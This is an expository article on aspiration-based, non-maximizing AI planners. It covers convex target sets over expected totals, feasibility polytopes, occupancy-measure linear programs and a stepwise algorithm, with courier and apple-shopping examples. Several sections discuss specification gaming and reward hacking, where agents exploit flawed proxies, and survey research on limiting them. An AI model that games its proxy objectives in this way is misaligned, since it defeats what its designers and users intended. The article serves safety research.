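# Multi-criteria aspiration sets and secondary safety criteria in non-maximizing planners

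## What does it mean to give a planner a set of acceptable outcomes?

An aspiration set defines a goal for an automated planner. The user picks several measurable quantities and specifies which combinations of their average values are acceptable, and the planner looks for a plan whose averages fall within that set. Usually many plans qualify, so the planner needs another criterion for choosing among them. Researchers working on these designs want that criterion to be safety, such as a preference for plans whose results vary little or that leave the surroundings much as they were. This small, recent body of work belongs to the part of AI safety research that seeks alternatives to agents that maximize a score.

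Most of this work comes from one project, SatisfIA, which Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Its website describes a team of about fifteen part-time volunteers and lists as partners the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and two research training programmes, AI Safety Camp and SPAR. The project began with reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, but most of the early problems came from the learning algorithms rather than the goals under study. Heitzig then switched to planning with a known model of the world. In March 2024, he began collecting the team's results in a sequence of forum posts, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*. The early posts deal with a single quantity. A month later, Heitzig, Joss Oliver and colleagues sketched the extension to several quantities in *Outlook: dealing with complexity*, and a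 paper by Simon Dima, Simon Fischer, Heitzig and Oliver (2024, corrected 2025) worked it out with proofs.

### States, policies and Totals

A planner is a program that uses a model of its surroundings to work out the consequences of possible actions before it takes any. The model is usually a Markov decision process, which lists the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of the agent taking each action in each state. An episode is one run from the starting state to a terminal state. In the SatisfIA designs, the model is finite and acyclic, which means that no state can recur within an episode. Including the time step in the state is enough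 to ensure this.

*Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that shops for apples. From home, the robot can walk to the market, which always works, take public transport, or stay where it is. Public transport reaches the market before closing time with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings the robot home with nothing. At the market, the robot buys either one or two packs of three apples.

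A textbook Markov decision process also contains a reward for each step, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The SatisfIA designs replace the reward with evaluation metrics. An evaluation metric is a measured quantity that adds up over an episode and the user does not necessarily want to be large. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer give global mean temperature, a client's body mass and the horizontal position of the agent's right thumb as examples. The change in a metric during one step is the Delta, and the sum of the Deltas over the episode is the Total.

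Because of chance, the same policy can produce different Totals on different days. The expected Total is the average of the possible Totals, weighted by their probabilities. If the robot takes public transport and plans to buy two packs, it brings home six apples with probability 2/3 and none with probability 1/3, so the expected Total is 4. The robot never brings home exactly four apples, and this difference between the average and any single day's Total matters later.

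### Ten pieces of fruit for ten euros

With several metrics, the Total becomes a vector with one entry per metric, and the user states the goal as a convex set of such vectors. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, which is true of a disc but not of a ring.

Suppose a user wants ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any mixture, for at most one euro each. There are three evaluation metrics: the number of oranges o, the number of apples a, and the money spent c. The aspiration set is

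E = {(o, a, c) : o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0, o + a = 10, 0 ≤ c ≤ o + a}.

In three-dimensional space this is a flat rectangle. One side runs from "ten oranges" to "ten apples", the other from "free" to "ten euros". Every point on it is equally acceptable because the user has expressed no preference between the two kinds of fruit, or between spending six euros and spending nine. If nine to eleven pieces of fruit are acceptable, the condition o + a = 10 becomes 9 ≤ o + a ≤ 11, and the rectangle becomes a solid with a sloping top, because the permitted spending now rises with the amount of fruit.

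The set of acceptable expected Totals is convex because agents can randomize. An agent that tosses a coin between two policies gets an expected Total halfway between theirs. If both lie in a convex set, the halfway point does too, so mixing acceptable policies can never produce an unacceptable one. However, a user who wants either ten oranges or ten apples, but not a mix, cannot express this in terms of expected Totals, because a coin toss between the two has the same expected Total as a bag of five oranges and five apples.

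An agent can also meet an aspiration on average when individual outcomes are far from it. If it brings home 19 pieces of fruit for 5 euros on half of all days and a single apple for 15 euros on the other half, it averages ten pieces for ten euros. This meets the aspiration, but on half the days the agent pays fifteen times the price per piece that the user had in mind.

Meeting a target only in expectation can be tolerable for a recurring errand. In an example from Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, a household eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep 5 in reserve, so each week it asks for 21 + (5 − x) apples, where x is the current stock. A poor week raises the next week's target, and the deviations roughly cancel as long as they are not too large. A task that happens once offers no later chance to make up for a deviation. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer imagine an agent that has to restore the pre-industrial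 climate, with global mean temperature as its only metric. It could meet the target in expectation by randomizing, with the right probabilities, between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. An expected Total inside the aspiration set is therefore a weak assurance by itself, and much of the safety has to come from how the agent gets there.

### Wanted and unwanted events

Sometimes a user cares whether something happens and not how much of it there is. The same machinery covers this case. Let a metric stay at zero throughout the episode and rise by 1 at the end if the event has occurred. Its expected Total is then simply the probability of the event. With d such metrics, of which k stand for wanted events that should each have probability at least α, and the rest for unwanted events that should each have probability at most β, the aspiration set is

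E = [α, 1]ᵏ × [0, β]ᵈ⁻ᵏ,

which is a box. The bounds can also differ from event to event. For a delivery robot one might ask that the parcel arrive with probability at least 0.95, that it suffer damage with probability at most 0.02, and that anyone come to harm with probability at most 0.0001. These are three intervals at right angles to each other, and the robot's task is to get the three probabilities into the box they form.

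The events may overlap or depend on one another, as long as some policy can meet all the bounds. But the box limits each probability separately, so two wanted events that each have probability 0.9 may fail to occur together in up to a fifth of episodes. A user who needs both events in the same episode has to add the probability of that as another metric.

### Maximizers and satisficers

A maximizer is an agent that searches for the action or policy with the highest value of a given function and takes it. The definition must include the search because, for any action, someone could write down afterwards a function whose value is highest for that action, so without the search every agent would count as a maximizer.

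A user who sends a maximizer shopping has to combine oranges, apples and euros into one number. Suppose each piece of fruit earns one point and each euro spent loses one. If apples cost 80 cents each, every additional apple adds 0.2 points, so the agent buys until the market runs out of apples or it runs out of money. If oranges earn 1.01 points and cost the same as apples, the agent buys no apples whenever a cap on quantity forces it to choose between them. The user may not have wanted either result. The user can patch the function, but each patch may introduce another mistake, and the agent will exploit whichever remaining mistakes earn the most points.

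SatisfIA's designers distrust maximization mainly because it can lead to specification gaming, in which an agent achieves a high score in a way its makers did not intend, often through extreme or nonsensical actions. They connect this problem with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target. They also doubt that anyone could write down a function that is safe to maximize, because people agree so little about morals and it would be hard to verify that a machine follows a very complicated formula.

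Once the expected Total is inside the aspiration set, the agent gains nothing by moving it further in any direction, so the task itself gives it no reason to look for outcomes where the metrics diverge from what the user intended. The set does not improve the metrics themselves, so it can still contain outcomes the user doesn't want, such as ten rotten apples for fifty cents in the fruit set.

Economists have a much older alternative to the maximizer: the satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose value reaches a threshold. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that real people cannot carry out the calculations that classical theory requires. He described someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable and takes an offer that reaches it. He called this threshold an "aspiration level", a term from psychology, and in a companion paper of 1956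 he used the verb "satisfice" for this kind of choice. Simon recognized the obvious objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One of his answers was that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

Simon was concerned with computational effort, not safety. He roughly estimated that looking only for clearly won positions in a chess middle game reduced the lines of play to examine from about 10²⁴ to fewer than 100. He also anticipated goals with several components, and complained that "the classical theory does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples."

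An aspiration set differs from Simon's threshold mainly in having an upper limit. As Heitzig, Dima and Fischer point out, an agent that must make the expected Total at least as large as some value could still maximize it. For example, a satisficer told to get at least ten apples may bring home ten thousand. Simon's procedure is stricter in another respect, because it looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, whereas the SatisfIA team's aspiration sets constrain only the average outcome.

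The project's website calls its approach fundamentally different from satisficing, on the ground that a satisficer still has a function of which more is better. This seems a little too strong. Take a single metric and put the upper end of the acceptable interval at the highest expected Total that any policy can reach, and the result is a satisficer's goal. The protection comes from the ceiling, and the user has to supply it. The website's own example, a climate-managing system that should keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering world GDP, has a ceiling on temperature and none on GDP. (A quantilizer, which draws at random from the top fraction of a base distribution of actions, also ranks its actions by a single score.)

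### Meeting the set, then choosing within it

The team assumes several hypotheses for the sake of argument. One is that a powerful AI system should not be allowed to maximize any function of the state or trajectory of the world. The system may still optimize some properties of itself rather than of the world, such as how random its policy is. Another is that programmers must write the core decision algorithm by hand, so that its properties are known in advance and can be proved. This rules out a single large neural network that learns how to make decisions through training, which sets the project apart from most current AI development. The team also assumes that some useful safety criteria are generic and largely independent of concrete human values. Candidates include how much an agent randomizes, how much it changes its environment, how novel its behaviour is, and how drastically it could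 alter the world if it tried.

These criteria have work to do because an aspiration leaves so much open. The apple-shopping robot shows how much. Three numbers describe its policy completely: the probability w that it walks, the probability b that it takes public transport (it stays at home otherwise), and the probability q that it buys two packs once it is at the market. Its expected Total is

(w + ⅔b)(3 + 3q).

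A maximizer has only one choice, w = 1 and q = 1, which yields six apples. If the goal is an expected Total of exactly three, the acceptable policies form a surface in the space of the three numbers. If any expected Total from three to four is acceptable, they fill a solid region. This region includes walking and buying one pack, which yields three apples every time; taking public transport and buying two packs, which leaves the household without apples one day in three; and tossing a coin to decide between staying at home and walking to buy six apples. All three policies meet the aspiration, but few households would be indifferent between them.

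The agent therefore first works out which actions, and in what mixture, keep the expected Total inside the aspiration set. It then chooses among these using safety criteria, which are scores unrelated to the task.

But a safety criterion is a score that someone has to write down. An agent that always takes the action with the best score for, say, low disruption is minimizing a function of what happens in the world, which the project's first hypothesis forbids. If that score omits something, the agent has the same incentive to exploit the omission as any reward maximizer. The value of the whole design therefore depends on whether the safety criteria make the agent's behaviour less extreme or bring optimization back in another form.

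## Which expected outcomes can an agent reach, and where should the target set lie?

A planner must work out which expected Totals it can reach before it can aim for an aspiration set. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) defines two kinds of feasibility set. The set V(s) contains every expected future Total that some policy can produce from state s onwards. The set Q(s, a) contains those still possible once the agent has chosen action a in state s.

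For example, a courier robot might have a two-day job. Each day it rests, works carefully or rushes. The user tracks two metrics, deliveries and disturbance to the neighbourhood. A day of rest adds (0, 0), a careful day adds (2, 1) and a rushed day adds (4, 4). The outcomes are deterministic, and the state is the current day.

### Working backwards from the last day

After the second day nothing more can happen, so the feasibility set then contains only (0, 0). On the morning of the second day the courier can add (0, 0), (2, 1) or (4, 4), or it can randomize among them to get any weighted average of the three in expectation. V(day 2) is therefore the triangle with these three corners.

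On the first day, each action shifts that triangle by whatever the action adds. Rest leaves it in place. A careful day moves its corners to (2, 1), (4, 2) and (6, 5), and a rushed day moves them to (4, 4), (6, 5) and (8, 8). The courier can also randomize between actions on the first day, which fills the gaps between the three triangles. V(day 1) is therefore a larger triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 2) and (8, 8).

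The general recursions have the same form:

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s, a)(s′) · ( f(s, a, s′) + V(s′) )

V(s) = ⋃ₚ Σₐ p(a) · Q(s, a)

Here T(s, a)(s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, f(s, a, s′) is the Delta for that step, and p runs over all probability distributions on the actions. The sums use set arithmetic. Adding a vector to a set shifts the set, multiplying a set by a number scales it, and adding two sets gives every sum of a point from one and a point from the other.

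The environment fixes the probabilities in the first formula, and the agent chooses them in the second. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that day 2 is a public holiday, when the courier can only rest. This halves what the courier can expect to add after day 1, so each of the three first-day triangles shrinks to half its size.

Feasibility sets are convex polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides and finitely many corners, such as triangles and cubes. The recursion starts from a single point and only shifts, scales or adds finitely many sets, or fills in the space between them. These operations all turn polytopes into polytopes, and in a finite acyclic model the recursion ends after finitely many of them.

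### Every corner belongs to a maximizer

The courier has nine deterministic plans, one for each pair of daily choices. They produce six different Totals, because the order of the two days doesn't matter. Three of these Totals are corners, and the other three lie halfway along the edges. Dima and colleagues prove that, in general, deterministic memoryless policies reach every corner of a feasibility set, and that mixing them reaches every other point in it.

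The proof begins by showing that memoryless policies can reach every expected Total that policies with memory can. For any policy with memory, we can calculate how often, on average, it takes each action in each state. A memoryless policy that chooses actions in each state in the same proportions visits each state as often, on average, as the original policy does. The expected Total depends only on these average counts, so it is the same for both policies.

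Every corner of a polytope sticks out further than the rest of the shape in some direction. A direction is a list of weights, one per metric and possibly negative, so a policy reaches the corner exactly when it maximizes the corresponding weighted sum of the metrics. This sum works like an ordinary reward, so the agent can maximize it without randomizing, by working back from the end and choosing an action with the highest value in each state. Some deterministic memoryless policy therefore reaches the corner.

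For the courier, (8, 8) maximizes deliveries, (0, 0) minimizes disturbance, and (4, 2) maximizes deliveries minus disturbance. The policies that reach these corners are extreme policies, meaning their values are not mixtures of other feasible values.

A non-maximizing planner thus relies on maximizing policies to find out which expected outcomes it can reach. In their early sketch, Heitzig and colleagues choose several linear combinations of the metrics and compute a policy that maximizes each. The planner then uses the simplices that these policies span in place of the full feasibility sets, because the simplices are more manageable. It does not have to follow any of the maximizing policies.

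With d metrics, a mixture of d + 1 deterministic policies is enough to reach any given feasible point, so three are enough for the courier. For finite models, this follows from classical geometry. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, found a similar bound for agents that minimize one cost under several constraints. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, proved the d + 1 result for models that may have infinitely many states, provided that very long episodes are uniformly unlikely under all policies.

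### Counting visits instead of policies

The average counts in the proof make up the policy's occupancy measure, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state. If x(s, a) stands for this number, the expected Total is the sum of x(s, a) · f(s, a) over all states and actions, where f(s, a) is the average Delta of action a in state s. The counts cannot be negative. They also have to balance, because the agent leaves every state as often as it enters it, except at the beginning and end of the episode:

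Σₐ x(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ T(s, a)(s′) · x(s, a)

The counts for the starting state add up to 1. Any numbers that meet these conditions are the occupancy measure of some policy, and dividing each count by the total for its state gives that policy's action probabilities.

This turns planning into linear programming, the problem of finding the best point in a region with flat sides. The aspiration set adds linear constraints, and a standard solver either finds a policy that satisfies them or shows that none exists. Eitan Altman set out this approach in 1999 for constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximizes one quantity subject to limits on others. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) and *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) both build on it.

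Limits of this kind can make randomization necessary. Suppose the courier should make as many deliveries as possible while keeping the expected disturbance to at most 3. The best deterministic plan makes four deliveries. If the courier instead works carefully on both days with probability 5/6 and rushes on both with probability 1/6, the expected number of deliveries rises to 4⅔ within the same limit.

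The occupancy measure determines the expected Total, but not how much individual episodes vary. Suppose the user asks for an expected Total of exactly (4, 3). The courier can achieve this by being careful on both days half the time, resting on both a quarter of the time and rushing on both a quarter of the time:

½ · (4, 2) + ¼ · (0, 0) + ¼ · (8, 8) = (4, 3)

The expected outcome is moderate, but a quarter of episodes are extreme, with two rushed days and a disturbance of 8. The courier could instead draw a new action each morning with the same probabilities, which cuts the chance of two rushed days to 1/16. Or it could be careful on both days in half of episodes, and in the other half rest on one day and rush on the other, tossing a coin for the order. It then makes exactly four deliveries in every episode, and the disturbance never exceeds 4.

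All three policies have the same occupancy measure. On each day, the courier is careful with probability ½, rests with probability ¼ and rushes with probability ¼. A planner that evaluates policies only by their occupancy measures cannot favor the third over the first.

### How many corners can there be?

The courier's linear program has six variables, one for each action on each day. In larger models, the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of state–action pairs, while the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Most of these policies may not affect the shape of the feasibility set. For example, a courier with n identical days has 3ⁿ deterministic plans, but its feasibility set is still a triangle.

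In the worst case, the number of corners grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states. In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) constructed models with n states and just two metrics, the probabilities of reaching two particular states, where the number of corners grows at least as fast as n raised to a multiple of log n. The construction starts from an acyclic graph, so ruling out cycles, as SatisfIA does, doesn't prevent this growth. However, Etessami and colleagues also showed that deciding whether some policy can achieve a given combination of probabilities takes only polynomial time, because linear programming can settle the question without listing the corners.

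Only someone who wants the whole trade-off curve needs to list the corners. This curve, called the Pareto front, is the part of the boundary where improving one metric means worsening another. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, find it by moving from corner to corner. They proved that the policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in a single state, so each step takes little computation, but the method still takes as many steps as there are corners. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also uses single-state changes to move between neighbouring corners, for agents judged by long-run averages.

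The courier is a rare exception. Its plans at (0, 0) and (4, 2) differ on both days because the days are identical. If working carefully on the second day brought 2.1 deliveries, the plan to rest first and then work carefully would become a corner between those two points.

### Inside, on the edge or out of reach

If the user asks the courier for an expected eight deliveries, the only feasible point is (8, 8), and the courier must rush on both days to reach it. A target on an edge leaves slightly more choice. The point (6, 5) lies between (4, 2) and (8, 8), on an edge where every point maximizes 3 × deliveries − 2 × disturbance. A careful day and a rushed day each add 4 to this sum and a day of rest adds nothing, so the courier can never rest. A target on the boundary therefore makes the agent behave exactly like a maximizer of some weighted sum, even if no one specified that sum.

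The courier has more freedom inside the triangle. It chooses two probabilities on each of two days, so its memoryless policies form a four-dimensional set. Only one policy reaches a given corner, while a one-dimensional family reaches (6, 5) and a two-dimensional family reaches (4, 3). Safety criteria can make a difference only where more than one policy reaches the same point.

Freedom to choose among policies doesn't guarantee safety. Every policy with an expected Total of (4, 3) rushes for half a day on average, because no other combination of the three actions gives that expected Total. A safety criterion therefore can't reduce the average amount of rushing. It can only affect when the courier rushes and whether two rushed days fall in the same episode. Working carefully on both days is a corner, even though most people would consider it the mildest useful plan, so a geometrically extreme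 policy can be quite tame in practice.

A wider aspiration set solves this problem. If the user accepts three to five deliveries with an expected disturbance of at most 3, the courier can be careful on both days and never rush. Width also matters during the episode. Dima and colleagues point out that aspiration sets that shrink too fast leave fewer acceptable behaviours for later steps, while sets somewhat smaller than the feasibility set give the agent more freedom in its next action. But the user has to be content with every point in a wide set, including whichever corner a secondary criterion pushes the agent towards.

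Users will sometimes request outcomes that are not feasible. For example, the courier cannot make six deliveries with a disturbance of at most 3, because six deliveries cause a disturbance of at least 5. The guarantee that Dima and colleagues prove covers only aspiration sets that overlap with what is feasible. When a request is infeasible, it seems safer for the planner to report the problem and let the user change the request than to aim for the nearest feasible point, which here is about (5.1, 3.6). The nearest feasible point to a target outside the polytope always lies on the boundary, and this one lies on the edge where the courier has to maximize 3 × deliveries − 2 × disturbance. Its position also depends on the units in which the user measures disturbance.

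Adding metrics lets the user rule out more unwanted outcomes, but each metric with an exact target typically removes one dimension of freedom. A metric with an acceptable interval need not. Adding metrics also increases computing time. In the method of Dima and colleagues, the computation needed to choose one action grows with the fourth power of the number of metrics if the aspiration set is a simplex, the shape with the fewest corners for its dimension. Their general bound also rises with the number of corners of the aspiration set, and a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners. For example, limits on the probabilities of ten different events form a box with 1,024 corners, whereas a ten-dimensional simplex has 11.

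### Does staying off the boundary help?

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used the polytope of occupancy measures to explain why optimizing a flawed reward often helps at first and then does harm. They distinguish the true reward, which reflects what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which the agent optimizes.

Their explanation works for the courier. Let the true reward be deliveries − 0.8 × disturbance, and let the proxy be deliveries alone. The courier starts by choosing its three actions with equal probability, for a true reward of 1.33. The steepest way to increase deliveries is to replace resting with rushing and leave the amount of careful work unchanged. This raises the true reward to 1.87 by the time the courier stops resting and reaches the boundary of the polytope. It can then increase deliveries only by replacing careful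 work with rushing, which lowers the true reward to 1.6.

More generally, if the angle between the two rewards, seen as directions in the polytope, is less than 90 degrees, the first stretch of the path inside the polytope always improves the true reward. The path has to bend when it hits the boundary, and after each bend the true reward may start to fall. The risk grows with the angle between the rewards and with the amount of optimization.

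To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues trained agents in grid worlds, randomly generated decision processes and tree-shaped ones, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 runs. The effect is therefore common in such environments, but this result is weak evidence of how often it occurs in real tasks, where designers choose proxies deliberately.

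They also derived a rule for stopping in time. The designer supplies an upper bound θ on the angle between proxy and true reward. The agent stops as soon as its proxy gain per unit of distance travelled through the polytope drops below sin θ times the greatest possible rate. The courier's angle is about 49 degrees, which gives a threshold of 0.76. Its rate drops to 0.5 after the first bend, so it stops there. In the experiments this rule prevented the fall in every case, but it lost on average between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the environment. If the designer's bound on the angle is too low, the protection can fail completely.

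These results support putting a ceiling on a metric that might be flawed, since the damage comes late in the optimization. They don't show that the boundary itself is dangerous. Unless the rule stops the agent before its first step, the agent ends up on the boundary anyway, as the courier does. An interior target can also be worse than a corner. The interior target (4, 3) has a true reward of 1.6, the same as rushing on both days, while the careful corner (4, 2) has the highest true reward, 2.4.

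*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a different explanation, which does not depend on the shape of the polytope. It treats the measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, optimizing the measure does little harm. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the highest measured values may come mostly from error, and pursuing them can be harmful. This also favours a moderate ceiling, but one based on how far the user trusts the metric rather than on the ceiling's distance from the boundary. Limiting the agent's abilities may have a similar effect. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for its own model, that a sufficiently capable maximizer of a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, but that a sufficiently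 limited agent can use a crude proxy to improve on the status quo.

Later experiments suggest that distance from familiar behaviour matters more than distance from the boundary. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

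Both gains are relative to the base policy and in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure departs from the base policy's. The bound holds only if the new policy only does things that the base policy sometimes does. An agent that maximizes the proxy minus a penalty for this departure should therefore be less likely to do worse than the base policy.

The penalty on occupancy measures worked in a simulation of insulin treatment. The base policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and unrestricted optimization of a proxy that put the cost of insulin first lowered it to −599. With the penalty, the agent reached −47.6, close to the −43.4 of an agent trained on the true reward. A penalty on differences in actions gave −74.8, no better than the base policy, because slightly smaller doses at every step add up to very different blood sugar levels. Both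 penalized results are for the penalty strengths that worked best. A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), trains the agent against a worst-case reward constructed from estimated ratios between the two occupancy measures.

The type of penalty also matters. Language model training usually uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes large departures less severely than χ² does. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites a proof that this penalty can fail when very large rewards are not rare enough, because there is then always a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small penalty and a low true reward.

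An aspiration set constrains only a few weighted sums of the occupancy measure. Policies with very different occupancy measures can satisfy the same constraints, so the set does not by itself keep an agent close to familiar behaviour. A user with a trusted base policy could add a metric that counts actions the base policy rarely or never takes, and set a low upper limit on it.

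## How does a planner keep several expected totals inside the target set?

An aspiration set describes the average outcome of a whole episode, but the agent acts one step at a time. After each step it needs a new target for the rest of the episode, and these targets must average out to something the user accepts. Dima and colleagues do this with an algorithm that passes the aspiration set from states to actions and from actions to the states that follow. A linear program over occupancy measures would also find a suitable policy, but it fixes the policy for every state before the episode starts. The step-by-step algorithm computes aspirations only for states the agent reaches, and it lets other criteria influence the choice of action at each step.

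### Two conditions at every step

Suppose the agent is in state s with a state-aspiration E, a set of acceptable values for the expected future Total. It assigns each action a an action-aspiration Eₐ and a probability p(a), such that

Σₐ p(a) · Eₐ ⊆ E

where ⊆ means "lies inside". It then draws an action with these probabilities. Before carrying out the action, it needs a rule that gives a state-aspiration Eₛ′ for every state s′ that might come next, such that

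Σₛ′ T(s, a)(s′) · ( f(s, a, s′) + Eₛ′ ) ⊆ Eₐ

The agent carries out the action, observes the new state and repeats the procedure from there. It has to remember its current aspiration, because the same state can require different behaviour depending on how the agent got there.

Each aspiration must also lie inside the feasibility set of its state or action. This condition is the algorithm's invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and every step preserves it.

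We can show that the agent succeeds by working backward from the end. At a terminal state, the only feasible future Total is zero, so the agent meets its aspiration automatically. If it meets its aspiration in every state that can follow action a, then the expected Total after a is inside Eₐ by the condition on states. If this holds for every action, then the expected Total from s is inside E by the condition on actions. Repeating the argument for each earlier step shows that the expected Total from the start is inside the set the user specified.

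The recursions for the feasibility sets ensure that suitable aspirations always exist. Finding them is harder, since a feasibility set can have a huge number of corners.

### Simplices instead of feasibility sets

Dima and colleagues therefore replace each feasibility set with a simplex. They fix d + 1 reference policies and compute each policy's expected future Total from every state. These d + 1 points are the corners of the state's reference simplex, which is an interval for one metric, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three. Each action also has a reference simplex, whose corners are the expected Totals of taking the action once and then following each of the reference policies.

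The two conditions can still be met when simplices replace feasibility sets. Every reference policy begins with some action, so each corner of a state's simplex is also a corner of some action's simplex, or a mixture of such corners if the policy randomizes. Each corner of an action's simplex is an average of corners from the next states, plus the expected Delta.

The agent cannot reach feasible outcomes outside the simplex. If the user's target set overlaps the feasibility set but not the simplex, the agent needs different reference policies. Suitable ones always exist, because mixtures of d + 1 deterministic policies can reach any feasible point.

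For the courier, "always rest", "always work carefully" and "always rush" are natural reference policies. Their values on the first day are (0, 0), (4, 2) and (8, 8), so the reference simplex here covers the whole feasibility set.

### From an action to the next state

Every point in a simplex is a weighted average of the corners, with a unique set of weights. The agent can therefore translate a point in an action's simplex into a point in the next state's simplex by keeping the weights and replacing each corner with the value of the same reference policy in the new state. Dima and colleagues call this translation a tracing map.

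Suppose again that the courier's second day is a public holiday with probability ½. After a careful first day, the corners of the action's simplex are (2, 1), (3, 1.5) and (4, 3). If the courier aims for (3.5, 2.25), halfway between the last two corners, the tracing map gives (3, 2.5) for a working day and (0, 0) for a holiday. These average out as they should:

(2, 1) + ½ · (3, 2.5) + ½ · (0, 0) = (3.5, 2.25)

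Tracing works for single points but can fail for sets. Suppose the action-aspiration is the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), two next states are equally likely, and the step itself adds nothing to the totals. The tracing maps might turn this segment into one from (0, 0) to (2, 0) in the first state and one from (0, 0) to (0, 2) in the second. Corresponding points still average to a point on the original segment, but the agent can aim for points that don't correspond. If it aims for (2, 0) in the first state and (0, 0) in the second, the average is (1, 0), which is not on the original segment.

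The agent traces only one point of the set, the anchor, for which Dima and colleagues use the average of the set's corners. It then places a copy of the action-aspiration around the traced anchor in every possible next state, keeping the same size and orientation. The average of identical convex sets is the same set, so the condition on states holds. If a copy sticks out of the next state's simplex, the agent shrinks it towards the anchor until it fits, which at worst leaves only the anchor. The calculation for one next state doesn't depend on the others, so the agent can wait to see which state occurs and do the calculation only for that one.

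In their earlier sketch, Heitzig and colleagues rescaled the whole set linearly to the next state. This is safe with a single metric but can break the guarantee with several, as in the line segment example.

The tracing map requires the action's simplex to have full dimension, so that the weights are unique. The simplex almost always has full dimension if there are enough actions with enough possible consequences. It never does just before a terminal state, where it is a single point, but there the next aspiration can only be zero.

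### From a state to an action

Choosing an action takes more work because the agent has to find probabilities as well as aspirations. It starts at the centre x of the state-aspiration, again the average of the corners, and draws a line from x to each corner of the state's reference simplex. For each line, it lists the actions whose simplices the line meets, and this list is called a directional action set. The set always contains at least the first action of the reference policy for that corner.

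The agent picks a candidate from each of the d + 1 directional action sets and a free action from the full list of available actions. It can use any rule to make these choices, including a random draw or a score for safety.

The agent then gives each candidate an action-aspiration by moving a copy of the state-aspiration into the action's simplex. It moves the copy towards the relevant corner for a directional candidate and towards the centre of the action's own simplex for the free action. It moves and shrinks the copy no more than necessary.

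Finally, the agent chooses the probabilities. Let p₀ be the probability of the free action, p₁ to p_d+1 those of the directional candidates, and Eᵢ the aspiration of candidate i. A linear program finds the largest p₀ for which

Σᵢ pᵢ · Eᵢ ⊆ E

A solution always exists, even without the free action. The centre x lies inside the reference simplex, so some weighted average of the arrows from x to the corners is zero. The copy for each directional candidate has moved along one of these arrows. The agent can make the movements cancel by giving more weight to the copies that moved less. The resulting mixture is centred on x and no larger than the original set, so it fits inside E. If one of the copies didn't have to move, the agent can take that copy's action with certainty.

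For the courier, suppose the user asks for an expected Total of exactly (4, 3.5). No action has this point in its simplex, so the courier has to randomize on the first day. Each directional action set contains exactly one action. If the courier also picks careful work as its free action, the linear program has the following solution:

| First-day action | Corner it moves towards | Action-aspiration | Probability |
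|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | (0, 0) | (3.2, 2.8) | 5/12 |
| Work carefully | (4, 2) | (4, 3) | 1/6 |
| Rush | (8, 8) | (4.8, 4.4) | 5/12 |

The probability of 1/6 is the largest possible for these three action-aspirations, but the task allows a larger one. If the courier aimed for (4, 4) after a day of rest and also after a rushed day, it could work carefully on the first day half the time. The linear program can't find this solution because the rule of moving each copy as little as possible has already fixed the aspirations, so the algorithm favours the free action only within the limits they set.

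The rule also stops the courier from working carefully on both days. When it works carefully on the first day, its aspiration (4, 3) lies on the edge of that action's triangle. Its aspiration for the second day is then (2, 2), halfway between resting and rushing, so it has to toss a coin between these two. Any target on an edge makes the agent act like a maximizer, in this case of disturbance minus deliveries. A target with some width in both metrics makes this less likely, because the agent then has to fit an entire copy of the set into the triangle. This keeps the centre of the copy away from the edge, unless the agent shrinks the copy to a point.

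Some safety scores depend on what the agent will do later, so the planner needs the probability of every action in later states to compute them. The basic algorithm doesn't supply these probabilities because it draws the candidates before it calculates how to mix them. Computing them directly would mean going through every combination of candidates. There can be up to |A|ᵈ⁺² combinations, or 81 for the courier, where |A| is the number of actions. A variant in the paper's supplement avoids this by averaging the action-aspirations within each directional action set and solving one linear program for these averages.

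### A free action and a counteracting one

With one metric, one reference policy minimizes the expected Total and the other maximizes it. Every simplex is an interval, and the only directions are down and up. If the free action's aspiration lies above the state-aspiration, the agent mixes that action with a candidate from below, and vice versa. The linear program gives the remaining candidate a probability of zero.

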